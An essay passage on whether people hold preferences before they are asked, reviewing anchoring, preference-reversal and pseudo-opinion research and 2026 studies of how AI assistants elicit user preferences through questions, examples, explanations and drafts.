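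In an experiment that Slovic describes, preference reversals came mostly from people pricing the long shot at an amount of money they would have preferred to the bet itself. He warns that calling this "overpricing" does not make their choice between the bets the true preference. Asking people to choose is also a way of eliciting a preference, and it draws attention to whatever differs between the options. One student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that his assessment of the long shot changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

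The inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $5. They should be willing to buy the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for $4, which leaves them a dollar poorer and with no bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students from the third experiment and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they understood how they could lose money. Two refused, saying that both answers reflected how they felt.

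### Prices from a Social Security number

An experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) suggests that people can answer a series of questions consistently without having known what they wanted. The researchers showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy one of the products based on their answers.

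The table gives the average price, in dollars, for four of the products among the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | 8.64 | 26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | 16.09 | 55.64 |
| Average wine | 8.64 | 27.91 |
| Rare wine | 11.73 | 37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers offered at least three times as much for each of these four products, and more than twice as much for the other two, a design book and a box of chocolates. Yet both groups offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball and more for the rare wine than for the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness* because the answers are consistent with one another but their overall level depends on an irrelevant number.

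They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine, so they might accept or refuse a bottle at $25. If they happen to accept, they then have to value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent. Their later choices make it look as if they knew all along what wine was worth to them.

Wine drinkers might take the number as a hint about quality, so the next experiments used something people could fully experience beforehand. In one, 132 participants listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant, high-pitched noise. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, participants named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60,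 while a group that had seen no suggested price asked for 44. All three groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close as they gained experience.

In another experiment, the first number people saw influenced their answers more than the latest one. Participants heard three different noises, each with a suggested payment. One group saw 10, 50 and 90 cents, and the other saw the same amounts in reverse. For the last noise, the group that had started at 10 cents and just seen 90 asked for 45 cents, while the group that had started at 90 and just seen 10 asked for 63.

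This matters when an assistant asks several questions. Suppose the user picks "funny" when asked about the speech's tone, then picks the funnier of two stories and a light-hearted toast. If the user chose the first answer arbitrarily and then tried to be consistent, the three answers are much weaker evidence that the user wanted a funny speech than the assistant might assume.

Some of the participants' attitudes were not arbitrary. After one experiment, they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that the milk had gone off. The suggested payment had no detectable effect on this ranking. The participants evidently knew how much they disliked the noise, but not how many dollars that dislike was worth. Suggested figures also affected choices that did not involve money. When Ariely and colleagues had people choose between the noise and an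 unpleasant drink, those who had first considered one minute of noise would tolerate 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would tolerate 162.

### Trying the anchoring experiments again

Psychologists call an irrelevant starting number an *anchor*. Later researchers have often found weaker effects on prices than Ariely and colleagues did. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the unpleasant-noise experiment, and a summary by the Nottingham School of Economics describes the effect they found as more modest than the original.

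Data Colada, a blog that checks research in psychology, argues that this second replication is inconclusive. The replication's effect was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original, but the margin of error included effects as large as 0.64. Nearly half of the participants' prices were 10 cents or less, which may have made a difference between the groups harder to detect.

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to settle the matter with new experiments and a combined analysis of earlier ones. They found that anchors affect what people say they would pay, but the size of the effect varies a good deal between studies, and differences in procedure did not explain the variation. Anchors had a larger effect when they fell within the range of prices people might plausibly pay, which fits the explanation by Ariely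 and colleagues. On this evidence, the threefold differences among the business students are probably a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

Yoon and colleagues mention that in two earlier experiments, 34% and 15% of participants thought their Social Security number was informative about the value of what they were pricing. People have much more reason to find guidance in an assistant's question than in a number like that. A user who reads "Should the speech be about five minutes long?" will reasonably suppose that five minutes is a normal length.

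### Opinions about a law that did not exist

Survey researchers can detect answers that don't reflect an existing opinion more directly by asking about something made up. The best-known example is *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), in which George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. When the interviewer offered them the option of saying they had no opinion, around a tenth or fewer did give one.

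Nobody could have had a view on this law before the interview, so respondents formed their answers during it, though not necessarily at random. A person who distrusts the government might guess that a law called the Public Affairs Act deserves repeal, much as Fischhoff's second view would predict. That answer would reflect the person's politics rather than an opinion of the law.

Most of the people who gave an opinion in the first version would probably have said they had none if the question had made that easy. An assistant that asks "Funny or tender?" leaves out the same option. Adding "no preference" should lead fewer people to make up a preference, but some still will. It could also hide some real preferences, because a person with a slight one may find it easier to say they have none.

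### Preferences that lean towards a decision

People can also influence their own preferences while deciding. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to imagine looking for their first job and to rate job features from −5 (very undesirable) to +5 (very desirable). The students then chose between two offers. One had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but a slightly below-average salary and little holiday. The other paid $1,400 more and had better holidays, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The students rated the same features again immediately after choosing, and once more a week later.

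A second experiment with 82 students repeated this with a delay of at most about 15 minutes and added another pair of jobs. The table shows how far the average ratings favoured the job the students chose. Zero would mean the ratings favoured neither job.

| Choice | Before seeing the offers | Just after choosing | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, a week's delay | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| First pair, up to 15 minutes' delay | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
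| Second pair, 10 minutes' delay | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

Students who took the better-paid job, for example, became less bothered by the cubicle and cared less about the private office they had given up. Their earlier ratings already leaned towards the job they chose, so Simon and colleagues describe the shift as amplifying existing preferences rather than reversing them.

The shift had disappeared a week later, and for the second pair it had mostly disappeared within ten minutes. For the first pair, the students who took the better-paid job still favoured it much more after ten minutes than they had at the start, and Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation. They point out that this shift was also gone after a week, but that result comes from a different and much smaller group of students.

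The students also rated how important salary, commute, office and holidays were to them. The average rating for the points on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6 out of 8, and after a week it had recovered only to 4.8. Some of the change may therefore last longer than Simon and colleagues' title suggests. The decisions were also imaginary, and people who had really taken the job would have been reminded of the cubicle every morning.

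The noise experiments did not show this fading. An arbitrary first price kept its influence there, but participants were answering similar questions one after another and could remember what they had said. The students choosing jobs, by contrast, learned that both offers had fallen through before they made their final ratings, so they had no decision left to defend. The user of an assistant could be in either position. Someone who answers five questions in a row has good reason to stay consistent, while someone who reads the finished speech a week later may no longer feel the preference that the assistant wrote it to satisfy.

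### Preferences that were there all along

Itamar Simonson makes the main opposing case in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He accepts that people construct many of their answers, but argues that they also have *inherent preferences*. These are dispositions to like certain things, and they exist before any question is asked but may stay hidden until the person encounters the right object. Someone who has never thought about pillows may give a different answer depending on whether the shop calls the middle one "medium" or "firm", but their neck will still be comfortable on some pillows and sore on others.

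Simonson's argument suggests that people can have a stable preference even if their answers about it vary. The person who could not say what tone they wanted for their personal essay, but worked it out after seeing drafts, may be an example. An assistant would have been wrong to conclude from their vague answers that any tone would do.

The reversal experiments are also a poor guide to how often questions shape answers in ordinary life. Lichtenstein and Slovic made the bets in each pair almost equal in value and designed them so that people would tend to choose one but put a higher price on the other. If one bet had been worth $4 and the other $40, nearly everyone would presumably have ranked them the same way by either method. According to Slovic, economists eventually made reversals disappear, but only in markets with repeated decisions, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

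Experience helps even without penalties. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, compare a first-time parent, who can't tell whether a heavy pushchair will be reassuringly stable or just hard to push, with a parent who has owned a heavy one and is certain that the next will be light. To see how such certainty develops, they had 84 students learn about unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and pay. Some only read descriptions, and others heard the noises as well. The rest chose which noises to hear, from options that either involved a trade-off or included one that was plainly better.

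Preferences settled fastest among the students who faced real trade-offs. In two further experiments, making a choice and making repeated choices also made preferences more stable. These results support the common view that people construct preferences in unfamiliar areas and rely on established ones in familiar areas. A lawyer who asks an assistant for her hundredth contract probably knows what she wants in it, but someone who asks for a speech for a sister's wedding may not, because most people write one only once or twice in their lives.

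But the students may not have had a stable preference at the start. Their choices would look increasingly stable whether they were discovering what they already disliked most or had adopted a rule in the first few choices and kept to it.

### A biased answer or no preference

Suppose the user wants a tender speech but clicks "funny" because it comes first in the list. The question has biased the answer by leading the user away from their preference. Now suppose the user has no preference and clicks "funny" for the same reason, so there is nothing for the question to distort. The assistant sees the same click in both cases, but in the first it has made a mistake that the user could later recognise.

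To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to randomly assign people to two groups, influence the groups in opposite directions, and ask again once the influence had worn off. If people had real preferences, the two groups should move back towards the same answers. Otherwise they would have no reason to converge, and might keep the answers the question had prompted or give different ones for new reasons.

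Preference reversals alone can't show whether a question reveals a preference or creates one. A gambler who chooses the safe bet but prices the risky one higher may really prefer the safe bet and be bad at pricing, or may have had no ranking until someone asked for one.

The noise experiments come closer to showing that a question can form its answer, because Ariely and colleagues assigned the suggested payments at random and then tracked participants' prices for nine rounds. If participants had known how much they wanted to be paid to hear the noise, and the suggested payment had only distorted their first answer, the groups' prices should have converged as they heard it again. The prices stayed different, which suggests that participants had no exact price to begin with. But they remembered their earlier answers, so a wish to be consistent could also have kept a biased price in place.

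Simon and colleagues took the missing measurement of students' preferences before the decision, and most of the students' ratings later moved back towards it, as would be expected if the decision had temporarily distorted a real preference. However, the students chose their own jobs instead of being randomly pushed towards one. The opening ratings may also have helped to form the preferences they were meant to record.

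Only the survey about the imaginary law guarantees that people had no earlier view of the matter, and even they had views about government. Similarly, the people who ranked annoyances definitely disliked the noise but had no definite price for it. So asking whether a user has a preference is usually too simple. For example, a user may firmly want to honour their father but have no view on whether to do so in the speech or in a quiet word with their sister beforehand.

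### From a laboratory to a one-line question

An assistant's question has many of the features that changed people's answers in these experiments. The most obvious is the *default*, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Johnson and colleagues describe a natural experiment in which drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between car insurance with a full right to sue for pain and suffering and a cheaper policy with a limited right. In New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, 79% kept it. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, 70% kept it. When researchers assigned the defaults themselves, 53% chose the full right if it was the default and 23% if it was not.

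Johnson and colleagues give three reasons people stay with a default. They may take it as a recommendation, want to avoid the effort of changing it, or feel that they would be giving something up. All three could apply to "I'll mention your father unless you'd rather I didn't." A user who doesn't reply may agree, may assume that wedding speeches normally do this, or may feel that taking him out would be disloyal. An assistant that treats silence as approval can't distinguish between these cases.

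Order also affects answers. In one of the noise experiments, participants priced the same 300 seconds of noise at $5.56 on average if they had just priced a shorter noise, and at $3.65 if they had just priced a longer one. In Bing's records, answers further to the left tended to get more clicks. An assistant could shuffle its options to avoid pushing every user the same way, but the order could still influence each user's choice.

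People also judge options differently when they see them together. Ariely and colleagues mention a study of two imaginary politicians, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drunk driving. People who considered the candidates separately thought better of the first, but those who compared them preferred the second. The number of jobs is hard to judge without another number to compare it with. Someone who sees two drafts of a speech side by side might likewise pay more attention to the number of jokes, because it is easy to compare, even though the guests will hear only one speech.

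It is uncertain how large these effects would be when an assistant asks the question. Most of the participants were students, and they were pricing noises, choosing imaginary jobs or playing bets designed to confuse them. They were not waiting to read work they had requested. A user who clicks "funny" will see a funny speech within a minute and can still change their mind, which should correct some biased answers. But seeing the draft may also make a constructed preference firmer, because it gives the user something concrete to get used to. None of these experiments gave people a result based on their answer and then checked whether people who had been asked different questions ended up wanting different things.

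## AI assistants and users who have no settled preference

Besides asking questions, an assistant that suspects the user has no settled view can show examples, explain an unfamiliar term, offer a rough draft, or let the user say that the choice doesn't matter. Three papers from 2026 tested some of these methods. In two of the papers, people could judge a result made from their own answers.

### Shoppers who learn what they want

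Saracay and colleagues' model of such a user, CoPref (short for "co-constructed preferences"), simulates a shopper who starts with few opinions and forms more during the conversation. Every product feature is a search, experience or credence feature, the three kinds introduced earlier.

Each simulated shopper has a target item, x\*, and prefers whatever features the target has. If x\* is a black cotton dress with a collar, the shopper prefers black, cotton and a collar. At turn t, however, the shopper is aware of only some of these preferences. CoPref calls this set the preference state, S_t, and it grows after each message from the assistant:

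S_{t+1} = S_t ∪ {features that the message unlocks}

A question unlocks the search features it mentions, an example unlocks search and experience features, and an explanation unlocks search and credence features. The simulated shopper never forgets or changes a preference, and Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it easier to help than a real one.

In the sweater study, 56% of participants asked only for examples or only for explanations, and the rest asked for both. Gender was the only feature that was of the same kind for everyone, so CoPref classifies the features separately for each shopper.

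The study's success rates, 85% after examples and 75% after an explanation, are hard to interpret for three reasons. Any written answer counted as a preference. "I don't care" counted as a settled preference if participants chose it immediately, but not if they chose it after seeing examples, although someone who looks at six necklines and finds that they don't mind has learned something useful. The study also had no group that answered the same question twice without examples or an explanation, so a moment to think may have helped some participants more than the examples did.

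### CoShop

Saracay and colleagues used CoPref to build CoShop, a test in which an assistant helps 300 simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper is based on a real customer's records, and the target is usually the last thing that customer bought or rated highly. Over five turns, the assistant can ask the shopper up to 20 questions and show up to 10 items. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences formed so far, and the assistant succeeds if that item is the target.

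The table shows two models' success rates. In the first column, the assistant received all the shopper's preferences at the start. In the second, it had to learn them through conversation, but could learn any of them by asking. In the third, some preferences required examples or explanations.

| | All preferences given | Questions can reach all | Some need more than a question |
|---|---|---|---|
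| Claude Sonnet 4.6, clothes | 98 | 70 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, films | 92 | 51 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, books | 93 | 33 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, clothes | 97 | 84 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2, films | 31 | 31 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2, books | 60 | 56 | 6 |

On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 94.3% with all preferences given to 27.6% in the full test. Nearly two-thirds of that fall had already happened in the middle column, where the shopper could answer every question and Claude averaged 51%. Most of Claude's difficulty was therefore in learning a long list of preferences in five turns. GPT-5.2 provides better evidence about unformed preferences. It scored 57.0% when questions could uncover every preference and 27.7% when they could not.

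The size of that drop depends on how CoShop classifies the features a shopper can talk about. It compares the shopper's past purchases with the catalogue. Suppose the target is black and 10% of the clothes in the catalogue are black. Colour is a search feature for that shopper if more than 20% of their purchases were black, an experience feature if more than 5% and up to 20% were, and a credence feature if 5% or fewer were.

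CoShop's method measures how often people buy something, not how hard it is to form an opinion about it. In its simulation, 29% of clothes shoppers need an explanation of colour before they can say which colour they want. Price is the standard example of a search feature, yet only 14% can state a price limit when asked. Every simulated reader needs an explanation before forming a preference about the author. On average, plain questions can elicit only 17% of a shopper's preferences about clothes and about 9% of those about books. Real people could surely answer more, so CoShop probably exaggerates how little questions achieve.

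The success rate is also strict, because the shopper must end up with one particular item out of tens of thousands. On a second measure, which gives partial credit for similar items, Claude scored 87 out of about 100 on clothes, while a random pick from 500 items that fitted the opening request scored 68. A real shopper with few settled opinions might be happy with a dress nearly the same as the target.

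### How the assistants used their turns

GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of its questions were requests to confirm something the shopper had already said. One shopper wanted a plain black T-shirt. When a floral design came up, GPT-5.2 asked in a single message whether the shopper was still set on a crew neck, short sleeves, no pocket, no hood, no lining, a non-sports style, a men's medium and a price under $30. In 37% of conversations, it stopped talking to the shopper after two of its five available turns.

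No model volunteered explanations. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they told the assistant to keep its messages brief and to explain features "briefly", while the simulated shopper learned only from explanations at least a paragraph long. The models were evidently able to explain features, since both GPT-5.2 and Claude explained fabrics when a shopper asked, and the shopper then formed a preference for cotton.

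All the models showed examples, but often described them poorly. GPT-4.1 mini tended to repeat features the shopper had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced its descriptions with ones that listed every feature in the catalogue, the share of preferences that shoppers formed rose from 44% to 61%, and the success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Better descriptions would probably help real shoppers too, but a person would not finish reading a list of 77 clothing features, whereas a simulated shopper takes in every item.

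Showing users examples can help them form more preferences than questions alone. In one conversation from a longer version of the test, GPT-5.2 used up its 20 questions before looking at the catalogue. The shopper formed three preferences from the questions and one from an explanation. GPT-5.2 then showed six dresses, and the shopper formed six more preferences at once. GPT-5.2's next search found the target.

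### A preference fixed in advance

The same conversation also shows what the simulation leaves out. Early on, the shopper says it is open to any neckline. (It should have been able to answer, but the program that interprets questions made a mistake, as it did with 13 of the 50 questions that Saracay and colleagues checked.) After seeing the six dresses, the shopper objects that none of them has a collar.

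A real person who had no view on necklines would be unlikely to decide on a collar after seeing six dresses without one, and might well decide that a round neck was fine. The simulated shopper wants a collar because the target dress has one, and would have wanted it whatever GPT-5.2 had shown.

Saracay and colleagues say that their users construct preferences, but the assistant in CoPref affects only when a preference appears, not what it is. The shopper gradually discovers preferences they already had. This is a good model of someone who would always have liked waterproof boots and didn't know to ask for them, but a poor model of indeterminate intent, where the user has no preference to discover.

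CoShop can therefore reward an assistant for showing more examples, but it can't detect whether the assistant has steered the user. Showing only tender speeches would make a real user more likely to ask for a tender one, but a simulated user whose target is a funny speech would reject them all.

### Interviews about a social media feed

The participants in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* had no hidden target. The study recruited 400 people in the United States through two websites for paid online tasks. Each first described a feed they would like to read on Bluesky, a social network. A random half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kind of posts they enjoyed. The other half wrote a new description using brief written advice on the same points. The system built one feed from each person's first description and another from the interview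 or new description. Participants then saw both feeds in random order and rated 20 posts from each.

Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their first description, and 23% had no preference. Those who rewrote their description were almost evenly split. Interviewed participants liked 56% of the posts in the feed from the interview and 50% of those in the feed from their first description. This is stronger evidence than the sweater study provides, because people judged the posts they received.

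The interviewer usually suggested possible answers, so it is hard to know where some of the preferences came from. One participant wanted posts about the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners, and their first description did not mention tone. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some excitement from fans, and said that "no preference" was an acceptable answer. The participant chose "factual" and rated this essential. The system then excluded posts that contained only opinion or hype, and the participant later complained that the other feed had too many opinions. They may have always disliked hype and not thought to mention it, but the word "factual" came from the question.

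After each answer, participants rated its importance as "mildly preferred", "preferred" or "essential". The scale had no option for an answer that didn't matter, so even a casual reply was recorded as at least a mild preference. These mild preferences could accumulate and crowd out what people cared about most. One participant wanted posts about Star Wars and found more of them in the feed based on their first description than in the one based on the interview. Others found the interview-based feed repetitive. The interviewer had no access to the available posts, so it could help someone define an ideal post that didn't exist.

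The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Participants wrote their first descriptions before the researchers divided them into groups, so both groups should have liked the resulting feeds equally. But the odds of a higher rating for these posts were 1.36 times as great among people who had not been interviewed. The researchers suggest that the interview made participants think harder about what they wanted. Alternatively, the first feed may have looked worse beside a better one.

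This effect was about as large as the benefit of the interview, which multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.28 compared with the first feed. Interviewed participants may therefore have liked their improved feed no more than the others liked their original one. The researchers did not make this comparison, so the inference is rough. If it is right, the interview helped people choose between feeds without making them happier with what they read.

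### Questions built into the result

An assistant can also put its questions inside the work it delivers. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, studied AI systems that build small interactive tools on request, such as event planners. Their system, DITTO, marks decisions that the user might want to change. It might put a question mark beside a chart, offer alternative layouts, leave a slot empty, or show a rough sketch before building the final version.

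Twelve people each used DITTO for three tasks, in sessions of about two hours. They saw 330 marks and acted on 42% of them. Participants also said where 169 of their preferences had come from. They attributed 63% to seeing the mark and said the rest had already been on their mind. One participant said that without seeing the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it".

The participant who made that remark may have ended up with a better tool, or may have spent time changing one that was already good enough. The 63% figure also depends on participants correctly remembering where their ideas came from, and it is based on only twelve people, eight of whom had some training in design or in building interfaces. Even if they remembered correctly, a preference that "emerged" when they saw a mark could be one they already had without knowing it or one that the mark created.

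Participants rated the marks they ignored almost as welcome as the ones they used, at an average of 3.97 and 3.98 out of 5. Some said that looking at an alternative had confirmed that they liked what they had, a benefit that counting answers would not measure.

Responses to marks also varied more between people than they did for the same person across tasks. In a three-day follow-up with just three people, each developed clearer preferences about how they liked to be asked. It may help for an assistant to learn whether a particular user enjoys being consulted.

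### Examples, explanations and drafts

Direct questions are the quickest method for users who already know the answer. But if a user who wants a speech has no tone in mind, a question such as "What tone would you like?" requires them to imagine speeches they have never heard.

Examples let people react to options without having to imagine them, including features that nobody thought to ask about. But people choose from whatever they are shown, so six collarless dresses are a poor test of whether someone wants a collar. Examples work best when they differ only on the point in question. If the funny draft of a speech is also shorter and better written than the tender one, a user who picks it may be choosing it for its length or quality rather than its humor.

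Explanations help when a user can't judge an example by looking at it. A shopper can see the colour of a dress but not how the fabric will wash. But explanations can easily turn into advice. When the simulated shopper asked about fabrics, Claude described cotton, chiffon, linen and stretch fabric, then recommended cotton or stretch. The shopper chose cotton because the target was cotton. A real shopper who gave the same reply might have been expressing a taste or accepting the recommendation. An assistant could reduce this problem by explaining the differences first and giving advice only if the user wants it.

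A draft shows the user a whole result, including decisions that neither the user nor the assistant had noticed. The user doesn't have to answer anything and can keep the draft if it is good enough. But whatever the draft contains becomes the default, and a polished draft makes alternatives harder to think of. Before building DITTO, Kim and colleagues showed ten people finished tools made by Claude. When asked to consider changes, the participants requested 332. Several said that a polished appearance had discouraged them from changing anything, and one said his thinking had "converged" on what he saw.

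Users may be more willing to change a rough draft than a finished one. Users of DITTO acted on 47% of the sketches it showed them, the second-highest rate among its twelve kinds of prompt. One said that unfinished work is psychologically easier to overturn. The sketches were software layouts, so the result may not apply to writing. Still, someone who receives an outline of a wedding speech with a gap marked "a story about your sister" is probably more likely to change it than someone who receives three finished pages.

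A draft isn't neutral just because it is rough. A speech outline with a gap marked "your father?" raises the subject as plainly as a question would, and an outline without that gap makes it seem normal to leave him out.

### Saying that it doesn't matter

A user who says "I'm open to anything" might not mind what they get, in which case the assistant should choose. They might also not know yet what they want, in which case an example could help.

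CoShop conflates not having formed a preference yet with having no preference. Its simulated shoppers are told to say "I don't know yet" or "I'm open to anything" when they have not formed the relevant preference, and they may say the same about features they don't care about. In one conversation, a shopper told GPT-5.2 that it was open to any sleeve length and flexible about colour, and GPT-5.2 accepted this and offered to start searching. Saracay and colleagues present this as ending the conversation too early, but it would have been the right decision with a real shopper who meant what they said.

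The form in the sweater study worked better here because it separated "I don't care" from being unsure and wanting help. An assistant could offer the same choices in one line, such as "Funny or tender? I can also show you a few lines of each, or just pick one." A user with no preference can then say so instead of inventing one. If they leave the choice to the assistant, it should tell them what it picked, because they may discover a preference when they read the speech.

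## What an answer establishes if nothing was intended before

Suppose the assistant asks, "Would you like to mention your father?" The user had not thought about him when typing the request. After a moment they reply, "Yes, I would." The assistant should now write a speech that mentions him, but it is less clear what the assistant has learned.

### From a missing intention to a new one

The argument that it has not learned what the user meant has four steps:

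1. When the user asked for the speech, no fact about them settled whether it should mention their father.
2. An answer can't report a fact that doesn't exist, so "yes" doesn't report what the user meant.
3. The answer therefore records something new, which arose after the request.
4. A speech that follows the answer satisfies this later intention, not one that lay behind the request.

If the user would have said yes however the assistant raised the subject, then there was a fact before the question, but it was about how they would respond and not about what they had asked for. Most diners would accept a glass of water if a waiter offered one, but they didn't order water when they ordered the soup. If the user would have said yes to one wording and no to another, then there wasn't even a general fact about how they would respond.

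A user's own testimony doesn't establish that they had an intention before they were asked. Someone asked whether they meant to talk about their father at a wedding may sincerely answer, "Yes, of course I meant to," but they could be mistaking a decision they have just made for a memory. The answer may still reflect something true, such as that they miss their father, but that is different from having intended to talk about him.

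An answer can be new without being arbitrary, since the user may have worked it out from values they have held for years.

The user asked for a short speech for their sister's wedding, and a good speech satisfies that request whether or not it mentions the father. Following the user's answer therefore doesn't go against their original intention. But that intention gives the assistant no reason to include him, so the only reason to do so is the user's answer.

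### Discovery, completion and invention

The answer is a *discovery* if the user already had a preference but hadn't noticed it. In that case the argument fails at its first step. The answer can be right or wrong, and asking succeeded only if the answer was right. A user who wanted their father in the speech without realizing it, but said no because the question caught them off guard, has misreported their preference.

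The philosopher Michael Bratman's work suggests a different account. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that an intention is more than a combination of desires and beliefs. It is typically part of a larger plan, which helps people coordinate what they do over time. People sometimes settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. A later book (Bratman, 1987) treats these plans as partial, and *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) gives the example of someone who expects to be short of time at an evening interview. They decide beforehand how to handle certain questions and work out the rest of their strategy when the interview comes. The details they add in the evening weren't in the earlier plan, but they build on it.

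A user's plan to give a speech has gaps of this kind. If the question leads them to fill one, the answer is a *completion*. It can't be inaccurate, because there was no earlier intention for it to match, but it can fit badly with the rest of the plan. Bratman holds that, other things being equal, a person should be able to carry out their entire plan if their beliefs are true. "Yes" would fail this requirement if the user also intended to keep a promise to their mother not to talk about him that day. So asking succeeded if the answer fits the rest of the plan and the user can build on it.

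This account fits the decision about tone better than the decision about the father. Every speech has some tone, so the user would probably have had to think about it eventually. But a plan for a speech can be complete without any decision about the father, just as a plan to walk to the shop needs no decision about which foot to start with. For some users, asking about the father therefore creates a gap in a plan that was already complete.

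The answer might also be an *invention*, which the user makes up to get past the question, as people did when they gave opinions about an imaginary law. Saying "yes" is quick, and saying "no" may feel unkind to a dead parent. Asking has then failed as a way of learning about the user, even if the speech goes well. This may do no harm if the user would have been happy either way, but the assistant would be wrong to infer from the answer that they also want a toast to absent friends.

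The assistant sees the same "yes" in all these cases, though what the user says next may help distinguish them. Someone who adds a story about their father teaching their sister to drive has probably not just made up an answer to be polite, whereas "sure" fits every case. Even so, an invention can become a completion within a minute, once the user starts to remember stories.

### A question valued at 3 and worth nothing

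The value-of-information calculation works only when the answer reveals a preference the user already had. Suppose the assistant assumes that every user has a hidden preference for or against mentioning their father in a speech, and that the two are equally likely. A speech that matches the preference is worth 10 and one that doesn't is worth 4. Writing the speech without asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A reliable answer raises this to 10, so the assistant values the question at 3.

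But suppose this user had no preference and would have accepted either speech as worth 10. Writing one without asking would then also have been worth 10, so the question added nothing. If the effort of answering takes away 0.5 points, the user ends up with 9.5 instead of 10. The assistant is unlikely to notice its mistake, because the user answers, the speech matches the answer, and the user is pleased, as the assistant expected.

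The question may also have made one of the speeches disappointing. Once the user has said yes, a speech without their father may be worth only 4 to them. This doesn't matter if the assistant always follows the answer. But if it fails to follow it one time in ten, the result is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 on average. The user is then 0.6 points worse off for having been asked, even if answering took no effort.

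The theorem that free information can't hurt doesn't apply here, because ignoring the answer doesn't undo the effect of asking. In this example, if the assistant asked the question and then chose a speech at random, the speech would be worth 7, but the same speech would have been worth 10 if the assistant had never asked. This can't happen in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' model, because nothing in it can change the user's intent.

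In *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, the legal scholar Claire Hill (2008) describes a real case she heard from the economist George Loewenstein. A couple had a coveted invitation to a daytime event and planned to leave their fourteen-year-old daughter at home alone. Another guest, whom they didn't expect to meet again, asked whether they thought that was safe. They realised that they now had to stay at home, whatever the answer was, because it would be too horrible if something happened after a warning. The question probably told them little about the risk, but it changed what going out would mean to them. Asking about the father can have a similar effect, because a cheerful speech that doesn't mention him then becomes one that the user chose to leave him out of.

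Hill sees the same danger in business negotiations. She advises lawyers to be careful about raising unlikely and unpleasant contingencies, because discussing them can damage the relationship over a clause the parties may never need.

A question can also do good that the calculation leaves out. The user might come to value a speech about their father at 12, when without the question they would have valued any good speech at 10. That gain would be real, but it wouldn't come from information. It would also be hard to measure, because the user who gives the 12 has a preference they didn't have before the question, so the two scores may not be on the same scale.

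An assistant usually can't tell which kind of user it is talking to. Let p be the share of users who have a hidden preference, and suppose again that the assistant loses track of one answer in ten. Asking gains 2.4 points for users with a preference (9.4 instead of 7) and loses 0.6 for the others. The average gain is

2.4p − 0.6(1 − p) = 3p − 0.6

Asking is therefore worthwhile only if more than a fifth of users already have a preference, and counting the effort of answering raises that threshold. An assistant that assumes every user has a preference would always estimate the gain at 2.4.

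### Making up one's mind when asked

A defender of clarifying questions can accept all this and reply that people are entitled to make up their minds when someone asks them. Hill argues that it is often rational to do so: "Why should we know what we want before we need to make a choice?" Ranking every possible option in advance would take a lot of thought, most of it wasted. When movers ask Hill where to put her couch, she may think that the living room and the second bedroom both seem good, without preferring either. She decides then because she has to choose, and the decision is still hers even though the movers prompted it.

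The usual objection is that people without fixed preferences can lose money through a series of trades, as Lichtenstein and Slovic showed some of their students. Hill replies that this argument doesn't apply to someone who had no preference until asked and then keeps the one they formed. Even people whose preferences keep changing would probably notice after an exchange or two, and others would find the changes hard to predict and exploit. In the couch example, her reply shows that the user was not irrational to have no view about mentioning their father, but it doesn't show that the question was harmless.

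Bratman offers a reason to give such a decision weight afterwards. In Sartre's example, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. He thinks no common measure can compare the two. He decides to stay, then decides to fight instead. Each decision reflects something he values, so he governs himself at each moment. But Bratman argues that by switching he governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision. If Bratman is right, the user's "yes" breaks a tie and also becomes part of a plan that later decisions can build on. An assistant that raised the question again every day would make the plan harder to keep.

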